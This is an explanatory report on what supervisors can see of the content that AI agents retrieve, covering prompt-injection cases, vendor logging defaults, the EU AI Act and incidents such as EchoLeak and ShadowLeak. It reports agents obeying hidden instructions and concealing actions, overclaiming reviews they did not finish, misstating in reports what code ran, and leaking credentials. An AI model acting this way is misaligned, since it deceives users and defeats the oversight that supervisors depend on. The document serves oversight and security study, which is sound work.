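# What human supervisors can see of the content that tool-using AI agents retrieve and act on

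## Agents, retrieved content and what a supervisor can see

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search, a file reader or a mail program and taking in the results, until it writes a final reply to the person who set the task. Retrieved content is the text and images that the tools return, and a single task can bring in far more of it than the final reply contains. The agent's supervisors are the people responsible for what it does with this material. They may be the user who asked for the work, the developer who built a product around the model, or a security or audit team that has to account for the agent's actions afterwards. What they can find out about its conduct depends first on how the loop works and which parts of it they can see.

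### The agent loop

Most agents share the same basic cycle, which is well documented for Codex, OpenAI's family of coding agents. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the software around the model first combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends this text, the prompt, to the model. The model generates either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message without a tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. When the accumulated text nears the limit of the context window (the most a model can process at once), Codex replaces it with a shorter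 list of items that represents the earlier conversation, part of which is encrypted.

Consider an assistant with access to a mailbox. The case adapts a scenario from a public competition in attacking agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

1. The user asks the assistant to list any urgent emails.
2. The model requests a call to the mail tool, and the software fetches the unread messages.
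3. The messages enter the model's context. One of them concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, but it contains a passage that tells AI assistants to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.
4. The model requests a second call, which marks the deadline email as read. The mail tool confirms the change, and the confirmation also enters the context.
5. The model writes its final reply, a tidy list of the other urgent messages.

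The user wrote the request and receives the list, but the list contains no sign of the second call. When the user next opens the mailbox, the deadline email no longer appears as unread. Bolin points out more generally that a coding agent's output is not limited to its closing message, because tool calls can change files on the user's machine.

The steps in between pass through the developer's software, which can display or discard them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation of a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, lists a message for every model response and every tool result. Developers choose which of these to handle, and one option is to handle only the last message, which contains the final text and the cost. Many products display a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such histories too long and complex for people to inspect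 effectively. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, likewise start from the observation that the reply is often the only part of a session that the requester reads. In the usual design, then, only the final reply is sure to reach the user.

### Why the assistant obeyed an email

The passage in the marketing email is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that a third party places in retrieved content to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, since the email influences the agent although its sender has no authority to direct it. The attacker only needs to write something the agent will later retrieve, and does not need access to the agent itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber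 Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the CV for interview.

People often cannot see such lines even when they open the same document. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a large survey of web pages, found about 70% of planted instructions in parts of the HTML code that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Page styling hid many of the others. A user who visited an agent's sources to check on it would therefore miss most of the planted instructions.

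Older software has a similar weakness, which programmers know how to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a visitor's input as a command. David C argues that such a guarantee can't be built into a language model, because the model has no separate channels for data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Researchers took some time even to define this separation precisely for a model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition, which covers only single exchanges, and a way to estimate how far a given model achieves it.

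Developers tag each stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. But the model does not reliably follow the tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command worked in 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the models. When they added forged reasoning in the style of the model's own, success rose to 56–70%, and absurd reasons worked nearly as well as sensible ones. Rephrasing the forgeries to keep the argument but drop the model's characteristic style cut their success from 61% to 10%. The models were OpenAI's from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but the pattern is harder to dismiss. Ye and colleagues take it as evidence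 that models resist familiar attacks by recognising them, and that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

### Who can see which part

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), analyzing ways to make agents' activity more visible, point out that whoever runs an agent can in principle see all of its inputs and outputs. The operator may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. A tool's provider sees only its own part of the activity. In the email example, the mail company receives a request to fetch messages and a request to mark one as read, both with valid credentials, but it doesn't see the user's question or the assistant's answer.

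They also distinguish real-time monitoring, which can stop an action, from activity logs, which help people reconstruct it later. An audit log here is a record of events that the surrounding software keeps, as distinct from anything the model writes about itself. A trace records the whole run step by step, including the model's text, its tool calls and the results. The table shows what each observer could learn about the deadline email. The automated monitor is software and has no responsibility of its own, but supervisors increasingly use it to observe agents.

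| Observer | What can reach them | What can stay out of view |
|---|---|---|
| User | The final reply, the changed mailbox and, in some products, a history of tool calls | The planted passage, and the reason the deadline email no longer shows as unread |
| Developer | Every tool call and result while the agent runs | Everything before the last message, if the product's code handles only that |
| Audit team | Whatever the audit log kept, after the event | The text of the emails, if the operator chose not to store it |
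| Automated monitor | The calls and results that the developer routes to it, possibly in time to block one | The conflict with the user's wishes, if it receives the tool calls alone |

Mail assistants routinely mark messages as read, and the designers of the competition deliberately chose harmful actions that fit the agent's task. A monitor that receives only the tool call therefore has no basis for flagging it. To detect anything wrong, it also needs the user's request and the text of the marketing email, so somebody has to let it read the user's mail.

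### Five questions about one email

Whether a supervisor "could have seen" the planted passage can mean several things, and the answers differ even in this small example.

- Did the content enter the model's context? It did, with the other unread messages.
- Did any software store it? That depends on the log, which may hold the name of the tool and the time of the call without the text.
- Did anything show it to a supervisor? The final reply did not. A stored copy that nobody has a reason to open does not count as showing it.
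- Did it influence an action? In the example it did, by stipulation.
- Did the agent report that influence? It did not.

Influence is the hardest of these to establish. A trace shows that the marketing email came before the call that marked the deadline email as read, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, since some mail programs mark a message as read whenever anything opens it. Planted instructions also don't always have an effect. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran 2,000 injections against each of two open-weight models and counted an injection as successful only if the response materially followed it. One model complied with 800 and the other with 569, even though the set included attacks strengthened to succeed. A log that flagged every retrieved injection would have raised an alarm every time, including in the majority of cases where the model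 carried on with its task.

The planted passage contained instructions to change the email's status and to leave the email out of the summary. A log of tool calls can record the status change, but leaving the email out involves no call. A supervisor can discover the omission only by comparing the final reply with the messages the agent retrieved, so someone must have kept those messages.

A reply can mention an action without making it clear to the user what the agent did. Suppose the reply had ended with a remark that the assistant "applied the status update to item 14". The user has never seen a list with an item 14. Jiang and colleagues tested for this problem by having a second model read replies with access only to what the requester had seen. Of 480 replies from eight models, 54% failed, mostly because they referred to material in the agent's working context or used labels that the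 agent had made up.

### Silence about reading, silence about acting, and false reports

The ways a final reply can fall short of the trace vary in seriousness. The least serious is leaving out some of what the assistant read. When an assistant goes through forty emails and mentions three, the omission is what the user wanted. Reports also have to leave out some actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports from more than 5,000 coding sessions with the session logs. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, and supervisors would be no more likely to read it. The share of omitted actions is therefore a poor measure of whether supervisors missed anything they needed.

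Acting without reporting becomes a problem when the user would have wanted to know about the action or stop it, as with the change to the deadline email. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) gives a clear example from programming, in which a planted file takes the name of a software module and runs in its place. The agents triggered such a file in 62 trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 of their final reports.

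Even when an agent mentions the planted file, its account may be wrong. In one of those trials, the agent wrote that the file had never run, but an independent log showed that it had run 19 times. Nobody could have caught the error from the reply alone.

Agents also report work they did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked which ones they had opened. They used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if a tool call brought at least one line unique to that file into the agent's context. In more than half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed every file, rather than admitting the gap or leaving it unmentioned. The mail assistant would do the same if it loaded only the first page of the inbox and then told the user it had checked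 every message.

### Omission and deception

Many philosophers would want to know what the assistant believed and intended before calling its summary a lie, or even a deception. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers allow for accidental deception, but many use the broader word "mislead" for cases without intent. On either view, a person can deceive by leaving something unsaid. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", calls for experimental evidence that the system privately held an accurate picture of the facts while it misled someone. The deadline email was in the assistant's context, so the information was available, but this does not establish how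 the model understood it by the time it wrote the summary.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a thought experiment to show that an outcome proves little about whether a program is deceptive. A program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and does not admit it, and a researcher who looked only at those runs might call the program deceitful. But the coin flips are independent, and nothing in the program selects silence because it misleads. Shkolnikov also compares a model that follows a deceptive strategy from its context with a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote. This comparison fits the mail assistant rather well, since the plan to hide the deadline came from whoever wrote the marketing email. An assistant that misjudged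 which messages were urgent could make the same omission without any plan. Smyth and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent's report with its transcript and making no inference about intent.

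## What agent products and logging standards record and show

The mail assistant fetched its messages with a tool that its developer had connected, so the developer's software handled every message before the model read it. Web search often runs on the model provider's servers instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer search tools that work this way, and a developer who uses one sees only what the provider sends back. Suppose a user asks an agent which of two water filters removes more lead. The agent finds a page that reviews both, and the page's code contains a hidden instruction telling AI systems to recommend one brand. The page, or just its text, can be left out at several points between the provider's servers and the user's screen.

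### Search on the provider's servers

With Anthropic's tool, the model writes a query, and Anthropic's servers run it and pass the results to the model. This can happen several times within one request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, the response then contains each result's address, title, date of the site's last update and encrypted content. To continue the conversation, the developer must send the encrypted content back unaltered so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and restore the results to the model's context. A developer who stores every response will therefore have a copy of the filter review but can't read it. If the tool passed the hidden instruction to the model, the instruction is in that encrypted content, and a security team can't search for it there.

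The developer can read up to 150 characters of the source in each citation. Because citations support claims in the answer, they might well include a figure for lead removal but probably not an instruction to favour a brand.

In recent versions of the tool, the model writes and runs code that filters the search results before they enter its context. This saves tokens on long searches, but a page listed in the results may never have reached the model. The newest version also lets developers omit the filtered searches from the response, including the queries and page addresses. Anthropic includes them by default and offers the option for workflows that don't need the raw results. If a developer turned it on to keep responses small, the response would not show any page that the model didn't cite.

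Failed searches are also easy to miss. When a search hits an error, the response still carries the standard success code, and the error message is in the body. A log that kept only the codes would record the search as successful, even if the agent then answered from memory.

### Sources consulted and sources cited

The list of citations at the end of an answer can be much shorter than the list of pages the agent read. According to OpenAI's guide to web search, inline citations show only the most relevant references. The complete list of addresses the model consulted is often longer, and it appears in a separate field only if the developer requests it. Developers who use OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can't get the complete list. If the agent drew on the filter review without citing it, only a developer who had requested the complete list would find the page there.

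Even the complete list contains only the pages' addresses, not their text. By default, OpenAI limits how much search content the tool returns, so a supervisor can't tell from an address how much of the page the model received. Anyone who opens the address later may also see a different version from the one the model read, because developers can restrict the tool to stored copies of pages and the page's owner can edit it afterwards.

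Google documents two interfaces. The first returns the search queries, the addresses and titles of web sources, and a map that links each stretch of the answer to its sources. The second returns the queries, code for displaying search suggestions, and citations attached to the answer. Neither description includes a field for the text of the pages. The sample code for the second interface prints a line labelled "Cited text" under each source, but the text after that label comes from the model's answer. Anthropic uses almost the same label for an excerpt from the source, so a developer who switched from Anthropic's tool to Google's could easily mistake the model's own sentence for the evidence behind it.

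| Search tool | What the developer can read | What the developer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Queries, addresses, titles and up to 150 characters per citation | The full page text, which arrives encrypted, and filtered searches if the developer chose to drop them |
| OpenAI | Search and page-opening actions, usually with the queries, and cited addresses | The full list of addresses, unless requested, and the page text behind those addresses |
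| Google | Queries, cited addresses and links between the answer and its sources | The page text |

OpenAI requires developers to show users the citations as prominent, clickable links, and Anthropic requires them to include citations when they display the tool's output directly. The user in the example would get links to the pages the model cited. Developers who need the full text can connect their own search tool, so that the results pass through their software as the emails did.

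### Subagents, compression and folded panels

On larger tasks, an agent often hands part of the work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own contexts. A subagent that reads the filter review typically passes back a summary. The main agent then writes the final reply without having had the page in its context, so it could not mention the hidden instruction even if it reported everything it had read. OpenAI's platform for running agents lets developers search for a session, inspect its tool calls and subagents, and export the trace, but they would still need a reason to open that subagent's part of the record.

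Compression has a similar effect within a single agent. When Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter one, the text of a page may disappear from the context while a conclusion drawn from it remains. If that happens, the model no longer has the page when a user later asks what it contained.

Many product interfaces fold tool calls into a single line that the user can open, and some users have objected when a product they relied on started doing this. Even among Microsoft's products, displays vary considerably with their purpose. For agents that operate a computer, Microsoft provides a step-by-step transcript with the model's reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action, and by default it also stores the logs in a database for auditing and troubleshooting. Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, has an activity view that covers all of a user's agents. It shows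 what the agents are working on, whether they have finished and what they produced, and users can also review how an agent completed a request. This view helps users keep track of several tasks at once, but someone looking for an instruction hidden in a page would need the page's text.

### What consumer agents show their users

Muse, Meta's personal agent, runs on a separate virtual machine for each user. Meta (2026) promises a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. This promise is about actions, and the trail's value depends on how much of the retrieved text each entry preserves. If an entry recorded only that Muse had searched the web for water filters, the user could not use it to find an instruction hidden in the results.

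Meta also checks actions before they happen. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sending an email or buying something requires the user's consent. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so by reflex, so Muse doesn't ask again before carrying out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Marking an email as read is plausibly one of these tasks, in which case the user would learn about it only by checking the trail.

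According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent's record preserves some of the content itself. The agent takes screenshots of its browser window to decide what to do next, and OpenAI keeps them, along with the browsing history, in the user's conversation until the user deletes them. The screenshots would show the filter review as an ordinary visitor sees it, which is more than any of the search tools provide in readable form, but they would not show an instruction in the page's code. Deleting a chat also deletes its screenshots, so a user who clears out old conversations may destroy the only readable copy of what the agent saw.

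### What logs keep by default

Companies that run agents at scale usually rely on logs in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software produces about its own operation, includes conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (a span is the record of a single operation) sorts the details of each model call and tool call by how strongly it recommends recording them. The type of operation is required, and the tool's name is recommended. The arguments and result of a tool call are opt-in, as are the model's input and output messages.

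These defaults omit the tools' arguments as well as the retrieved text. If the agent opened the filter review with a page-fetching tool, the log would show that the tool ran but not which address it opened, because the address is an argument. In the email example, the log would show that the agent marked something as read but not which message, so an auditor could not connect the action with the missing deadline.

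Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should not capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often sensitive and large, which makes them expensive to store. Regulations may also apply, and a company may want its engineers to see how the system performs without seeing what its users wrote. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. A security team could then retrieve the text after a complaint, while most staff would have no access to it. This seems a sensible compromise, but the document still listed a common format for these references as future work. It also allows software to truncate messages, which could remove an instruction placed near the end of a long page.

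The conventions have since moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, reports that the conventions are still in development and that capturing content is still opt-in.

Datadog, a monitoring company, found that application logs may contain an agent's final call to another service without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. Datadog has an interest in this finding because it sells the fuller monitoring it recommends, but readers can compare the required fields with the optional ones to see how such defaults would produce this gap.

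### What Purview's Copilot records contain

Organisations use Microsoft Purview to audit their staff's use of Copilot and other AI applications. Its records go well beyond OpenTelemetry's defaults by identifying what Copilot opened. When auditing is on, Microsoft records the user, time and application for each user interaction with Copilot, along with the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, the record can give a name, an identifier, a sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or modified it, and whether the attempt succeeded.

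Each resource also has a true-or-false field that records whether Microsoft's software detected an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross prompt injection attack. An auditor can start with the files and emails marked true, but the field doesn't establish whether Copilot followed the injected instruction. A false value means that the software detected nothing, which could be because it missed an attack.

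The records identify the user's prompt and Copilot's responses by number and list the resources as references, without the text of any of them. An auditor who wants to know what a flagged email contained has to use its identifier to find it in the mailbox, which is possible only if nobody has deleted it. For the public web, Microsoft directs auditors to a field that contains "BingWebSearch" if Copilot used Bing for additional data. If Copilot had read the filter review, this field would show that it had searched the web, but not that it had found the review.

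Microsoft's standard auditing covers its own Copilot products and applications built with its Copilot Studio. Organisations pay separately for records of other companies' AI applications, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days.

### Chan and colleagues' proposal and the cost to privacy

Much of the policy debate about these records goes back to Chan and colleagues, who in 2024 assessed three ways of giving society "visibility" into AI agents, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Their concerns went beyond hidden instructions to include financial scams, colluding trading agents and a hiring agent whose bias takes years to show.

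Agent identifiers show other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. An identifier could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. It could also link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, its underlying model and the people responsible for it. If a bank's customers reported a scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the company running the agent and ask it to investigate.

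Real-time monitoring suits violations of clear rules, such as limits on spending or on the use of particular tools, because the software has to decide immediately. Chan and colleagues stress that it doesn't require anyone to store the agent's activity, just as a filter can delete a harmful text message without keeping a copy of the chat. They leave open how detailed activity logs should be, from brief summaries to a complete record of an agent's behaviour in a high-risk setting. Both the company that runs the agent and the providers of its tools could keep such logs. Some logs might need to be kept long after the agent stops running, since its effects can be delayed.

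Their objections to their own proposal are mostly about privacy. As agents take over more of a person's activities, a record of what the agents did becomes a record of the person's life. That record may be easier to compile than one of human activity, because so much passes through the few companies that run the agents. Those companies, or governments, could use it for surveillance. Logs may count as personal data under European law, and business customers were already asking for services that kept no logs. Logging retrieved text makes the privacy problem worse because it also exposes people who never used the agent, such as those whose emails are in a user's inbox.

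Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more data only where the risk is greater and limiting who can see it. Researchers might receive statistics, for example, while an investigator who wanted a named user's log would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. They also raise the possibility of data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the records. They don't argue for adopting any of these measures immediately. The measures also wouldn't cover every agent, since people can run downloadable models on their own hardware. For those agents, they consider asking website operators and computing providers to demand some of the same safeguards.

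Products now include counterparts to all three measures, though the paper may not have influenced their design. Purview records an identifier for each agent, Muse's Sentinel monitors actions as they happen, and activity logs are common. But Purview's identifier is meant for the customer's own auditors, whereas Chan and colleagues also intended identifiers for banks, websites and regulators.

The conflict with privacy also remains. Anthropic offers some customers an arrangement under which it retains none of their data, but the arrangement doesn't cover the code that filters search results. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to access users' content, including screenshots, for purposes such as investigating abuse or a security incident. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's Muse machine, but SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta vice president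 acknowledged it technically could. Meta plans a version in which only users hold the keys, so nobody else, including Meta, can get in. That would protect users from Meta, but after an incident only they could supply the machine's contents, and they may not know that an incident has occurred.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applications. The Act would therefore normally cover the recruiter's system that read a hidden line in a CV, but not an agent that compares water filters or sorts a private inbox.

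Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people identify risks, track the system's performance once it is on the market and monitor its operation. Under Article 19, the provider, which is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period in both cases.

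Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated results. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

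None of these articles expressly requires anyone to keep retrieved text. Article 12 specifies content only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For everything else it refers to events, and providers have to work out which ones matter. The Act's wording doesn't settle what a CV-screening agent must log. One could reasonably argue that a list of file names isn't enough, because nobody could trace a bad decision to a hidden line in a CV without the CV or a reliable reference to it. A provider could reply that a reference is enough while the employer still has the CV, and that further copies of applicants' data would be hard to justify under data protection law.

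The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The dates in the 2024 version may therefore no longer apply, and the current consolidated text gives those in force.

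### What documentation can prove

Vendors' documentation is strongest as evidence of what a supervisor could not have seen. If Anthropic's search tool returns the text of a page in encrypted form, a developer who relied on it could not have read the filter review in the response. A company's auditors could not have recovered the text from its OpenTelemetry logs if the company left the default settings in place.

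Product documentation is much weaker evidence of what anyone saw than of what they could have seen. A description of a field doesn't establish that a particular developer requested it, or that the software filled it in correctly. In 2025, a fault in Copilot left some file accesses out of the audit log that should have included them. Even a complete and accurate entry proves only that an auditor could have found it, and product manuals can't show whether anyone in a given organisation opened the log.

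## Incidents in which people could not see what an agent read

### File accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, accidentally discovered a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log while generating log entries to test a product his company was developing. He describes it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally recorded that Copilot had opened it. If the user asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it, Copilot read the file and answered as usual, but the log did not list the file.

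Microsoft's software most likely compiled the list of files from the links in Copilot's answer, instead of recording each file as Copilot opened it. This is an inference from the pattern, and another fault could have produced the same one. The explanation would also account for the entries Korman saw go missing when he had not asked Copilot to omit links, since Copilot may sometimes omit one on its own. If this is right, the model did nothing deceptive, and the fault lay in the design of the log, which should have been an independent check on the answer but omitted any file the answer did not link to.

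The user was best placed to exploit the fault. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competing company. An auditor would find a record of a conversation with Copilot that listed no files, and would have no reason to think Copilot had opened any. Microsoft stores Copilot's responses in separate compliance records, so an investigator who already suspected the employee might have found the summaries there.

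Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft classified the fault as "important" rather than "critical" and did not assign it a CVE number, the identifier that companies use to look up known software vulnerabilities. It first told Korman that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. When he replied that this was not Microsoft's published policy, it cited the "important" classification instead. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

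Korman objected that the fault was so easy to trigger that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log. Some of these organisations rely on the logs as evidence in lawsuits or to comply with American rules on health data. Microsoft's first argument is reasonable for future records, but the update could not restore entries already missing, and customers who had never heard of the fault would go on trusting their old logs. The gaps may date from August 2024 or earlier. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, pointed out the same logging errors at the Black Hat security conference that month.

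The fix seems to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes only one test, though it repeated the request that used to fail. Copilot was asked to summarise a document about the fault without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record included the files Copilot had consulted. The article also mentions a drawback of complete records, which the law firm Redgrave had pointed out. If a record shows that Copilot opened a file, however briefly, the other side in a lawsuit could demand to see that file.

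### Data leaks from deployed assistants

The log fault needed no outside attacker, but since 2025 security researchers have repeatedly found that an outsider could plant text that made a widely used assistant send its user's data elsewhere. In most of these cases the victim only had to use the assistant normally, so researchers call the attacks "zero-click".

The best known incident is EchoLeak, in which an email from outside a company could make Copilot leak files, messages and anything else in its context. The user could have found the email in the inbox but had no reason to look for it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the researchers could also make Copilot leave the email out of its references, so checking them would not have helped. Microsoft's software for detecting injected instructions also missed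 the email. If the detection field in Purview's audit records depended on the same software, an auditor would have found the email marked as harmless.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, a month before the public heard of the flaw. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

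In EchoLeak, the data left through the user's browser, where a company's security tools might have recorded it. In ShadowLeak, also from 2025, the agent instead sent the data directly from OpenAI's servers. The flaw affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that searches for several minutes and then writes a report, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concludes that an employer's web filters and monitoring software could not have detected the transfer, and the user's screen showed no sign of it. Apart from the attacker, only OpenAI could have noticed. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September.

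The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the network-security company Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click leaks in Copilot on 3 December 2026 (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). The victim did not have to open the malicious email, click on anything or approve an action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In all three leaks, the data left from Microsoft's own systems, so an employer's network monitoring would probably have missed it, as with ShadowLeak. Microsoft patched one flaw in September and the other two in November. When the researchers published, the public vulnerability database had details of only one of the flaws. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

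In another case from 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated that ChatGPT could retrieve a user's email and send it to an attacker's account in the same turn as it gave the user the answer they had asked for. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI has since fixed the bug.

The published accounts of these fixes focus on preventing data leaks and don't mention any change that would show users which email had influenced an answer. Google went somewhat further after researchers used calendar invitations to make its Gemini assistant open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's countermeasures included asking users to confirm sensitive actions. A confirmation request alerts the user to the action, but the user can approve or refuse it without learning that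 an invitation prompted it.

Agents can also expose secrets when nobody has planted anything. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that an engineer asked to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file containing an access token it needed, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for an internal personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service. When it then came across a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It told the engineer only at that point that it had leaked secrets, and recommended replacing them. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring tool that observed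 the sessions.

### Text that people and agents see differently

Even a suspicious user who opened the email behind one of these leaks might have found nothing wrong. Radware points out that an email's formatting can hide instructions, for example with white text on a white background. Both researchers and criminals have tried this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

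The technique also works in documents that people are supposed to read closely. In July 2026 a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion with instructions for AI models scattered through it in three-point white type. Any model processing the filing was to make its output agree with the motion. According to Search Engine Journal, the court discovered the instructions because somebody noticed that the pages had more white space than usual. The judge, who was working on paper, sanctioned the man. A clerk who had pasted the motion into a chatbot would not have seen the extra white space.

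Job applications are one of the few kinds of document for which there is an estimate of how common hidden text is. Mohan Zhang and co-authors analysed 196,682 real CVs and found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them, a figure they consider conservative. More than 90% of these contained no explicit instruction, only blocks of keywords meant to influence the model's assessment. Under the definition used so far, which requires an instruction, fewer than one CV in a thousand contained an injection. The distinction may not matter much to the recruiter, because in both cases the model assesses text that the recruiter can't see. In applications for a laboratory job, a Stanford researcher found hidden instructions, some of which also told the model not to disclose them.

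Web pages have more places to hide text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 15,387 planted instructions, about half of them in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself. A supervisor who knew to open the page's source code would find instructions hidden in comments or metadata but would miss those in the headers. An agent can read the headers only if its software passes them to the model.

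A website can also recognise an agent and send it a different page from the one it sends a person. The survey describes such defences as recent and not yet widely adopted. Google found a cruder variant, in which a hidden instruction is meant to send AI systems to a separate page that streams text and never finishes loading. If a website sent different versions, a supervisor who opened the addresses an agent had visited would see normal pages, and only a stored copy of what the agent received could reveal the difference. Surveys can miss the instructions too, because a website that reserves them for particular agents may send a harmless page to the survey's crawler.

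### Measurements of the public web

To gauge how often an agent would come across such instructions, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and reviewed the results by hand. They had to filter the matches because most came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

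Much of what remained was fairly innocent. Some website owners asked an assistant to change its tone, and others asked it to add context to its summaries, promote their business or stay off their site. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on the user's machine, but few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

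Google does not give the counts behind the 32% rise, so it could represent a few dozen new cases or several thousand. The comparison also rests on only two snapshots, taken three months apart. The rise is reasonable evidence that more people are trying this, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular agent is to retrieve a malicious page, let alone obey one.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or roughly eight in a million. Site operators were themselves responsible for four-fifths of them. Many were defensive, such as tests to identify bots or instructions not to reuse personal information, and the disruptive ones mostly tried to make the model produce nonsense. The survey found only 13 attempts at data theft across all its sources. It searched for known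 phrases, so it would have missed attacks with original wording.

Both studies found that data theft is rare on the public web, but both drew on Common Crawl, so their results are not fully independent. The archive also doesn't contain email, private documents or calendars, the channels researchers used for most of the leaks described above. An agent's exposure also depends on its task. An agent asked to compare water filters will visit commercial pages whose owners have a motive to influence it, and those pages may well contain injections more often than the average page.

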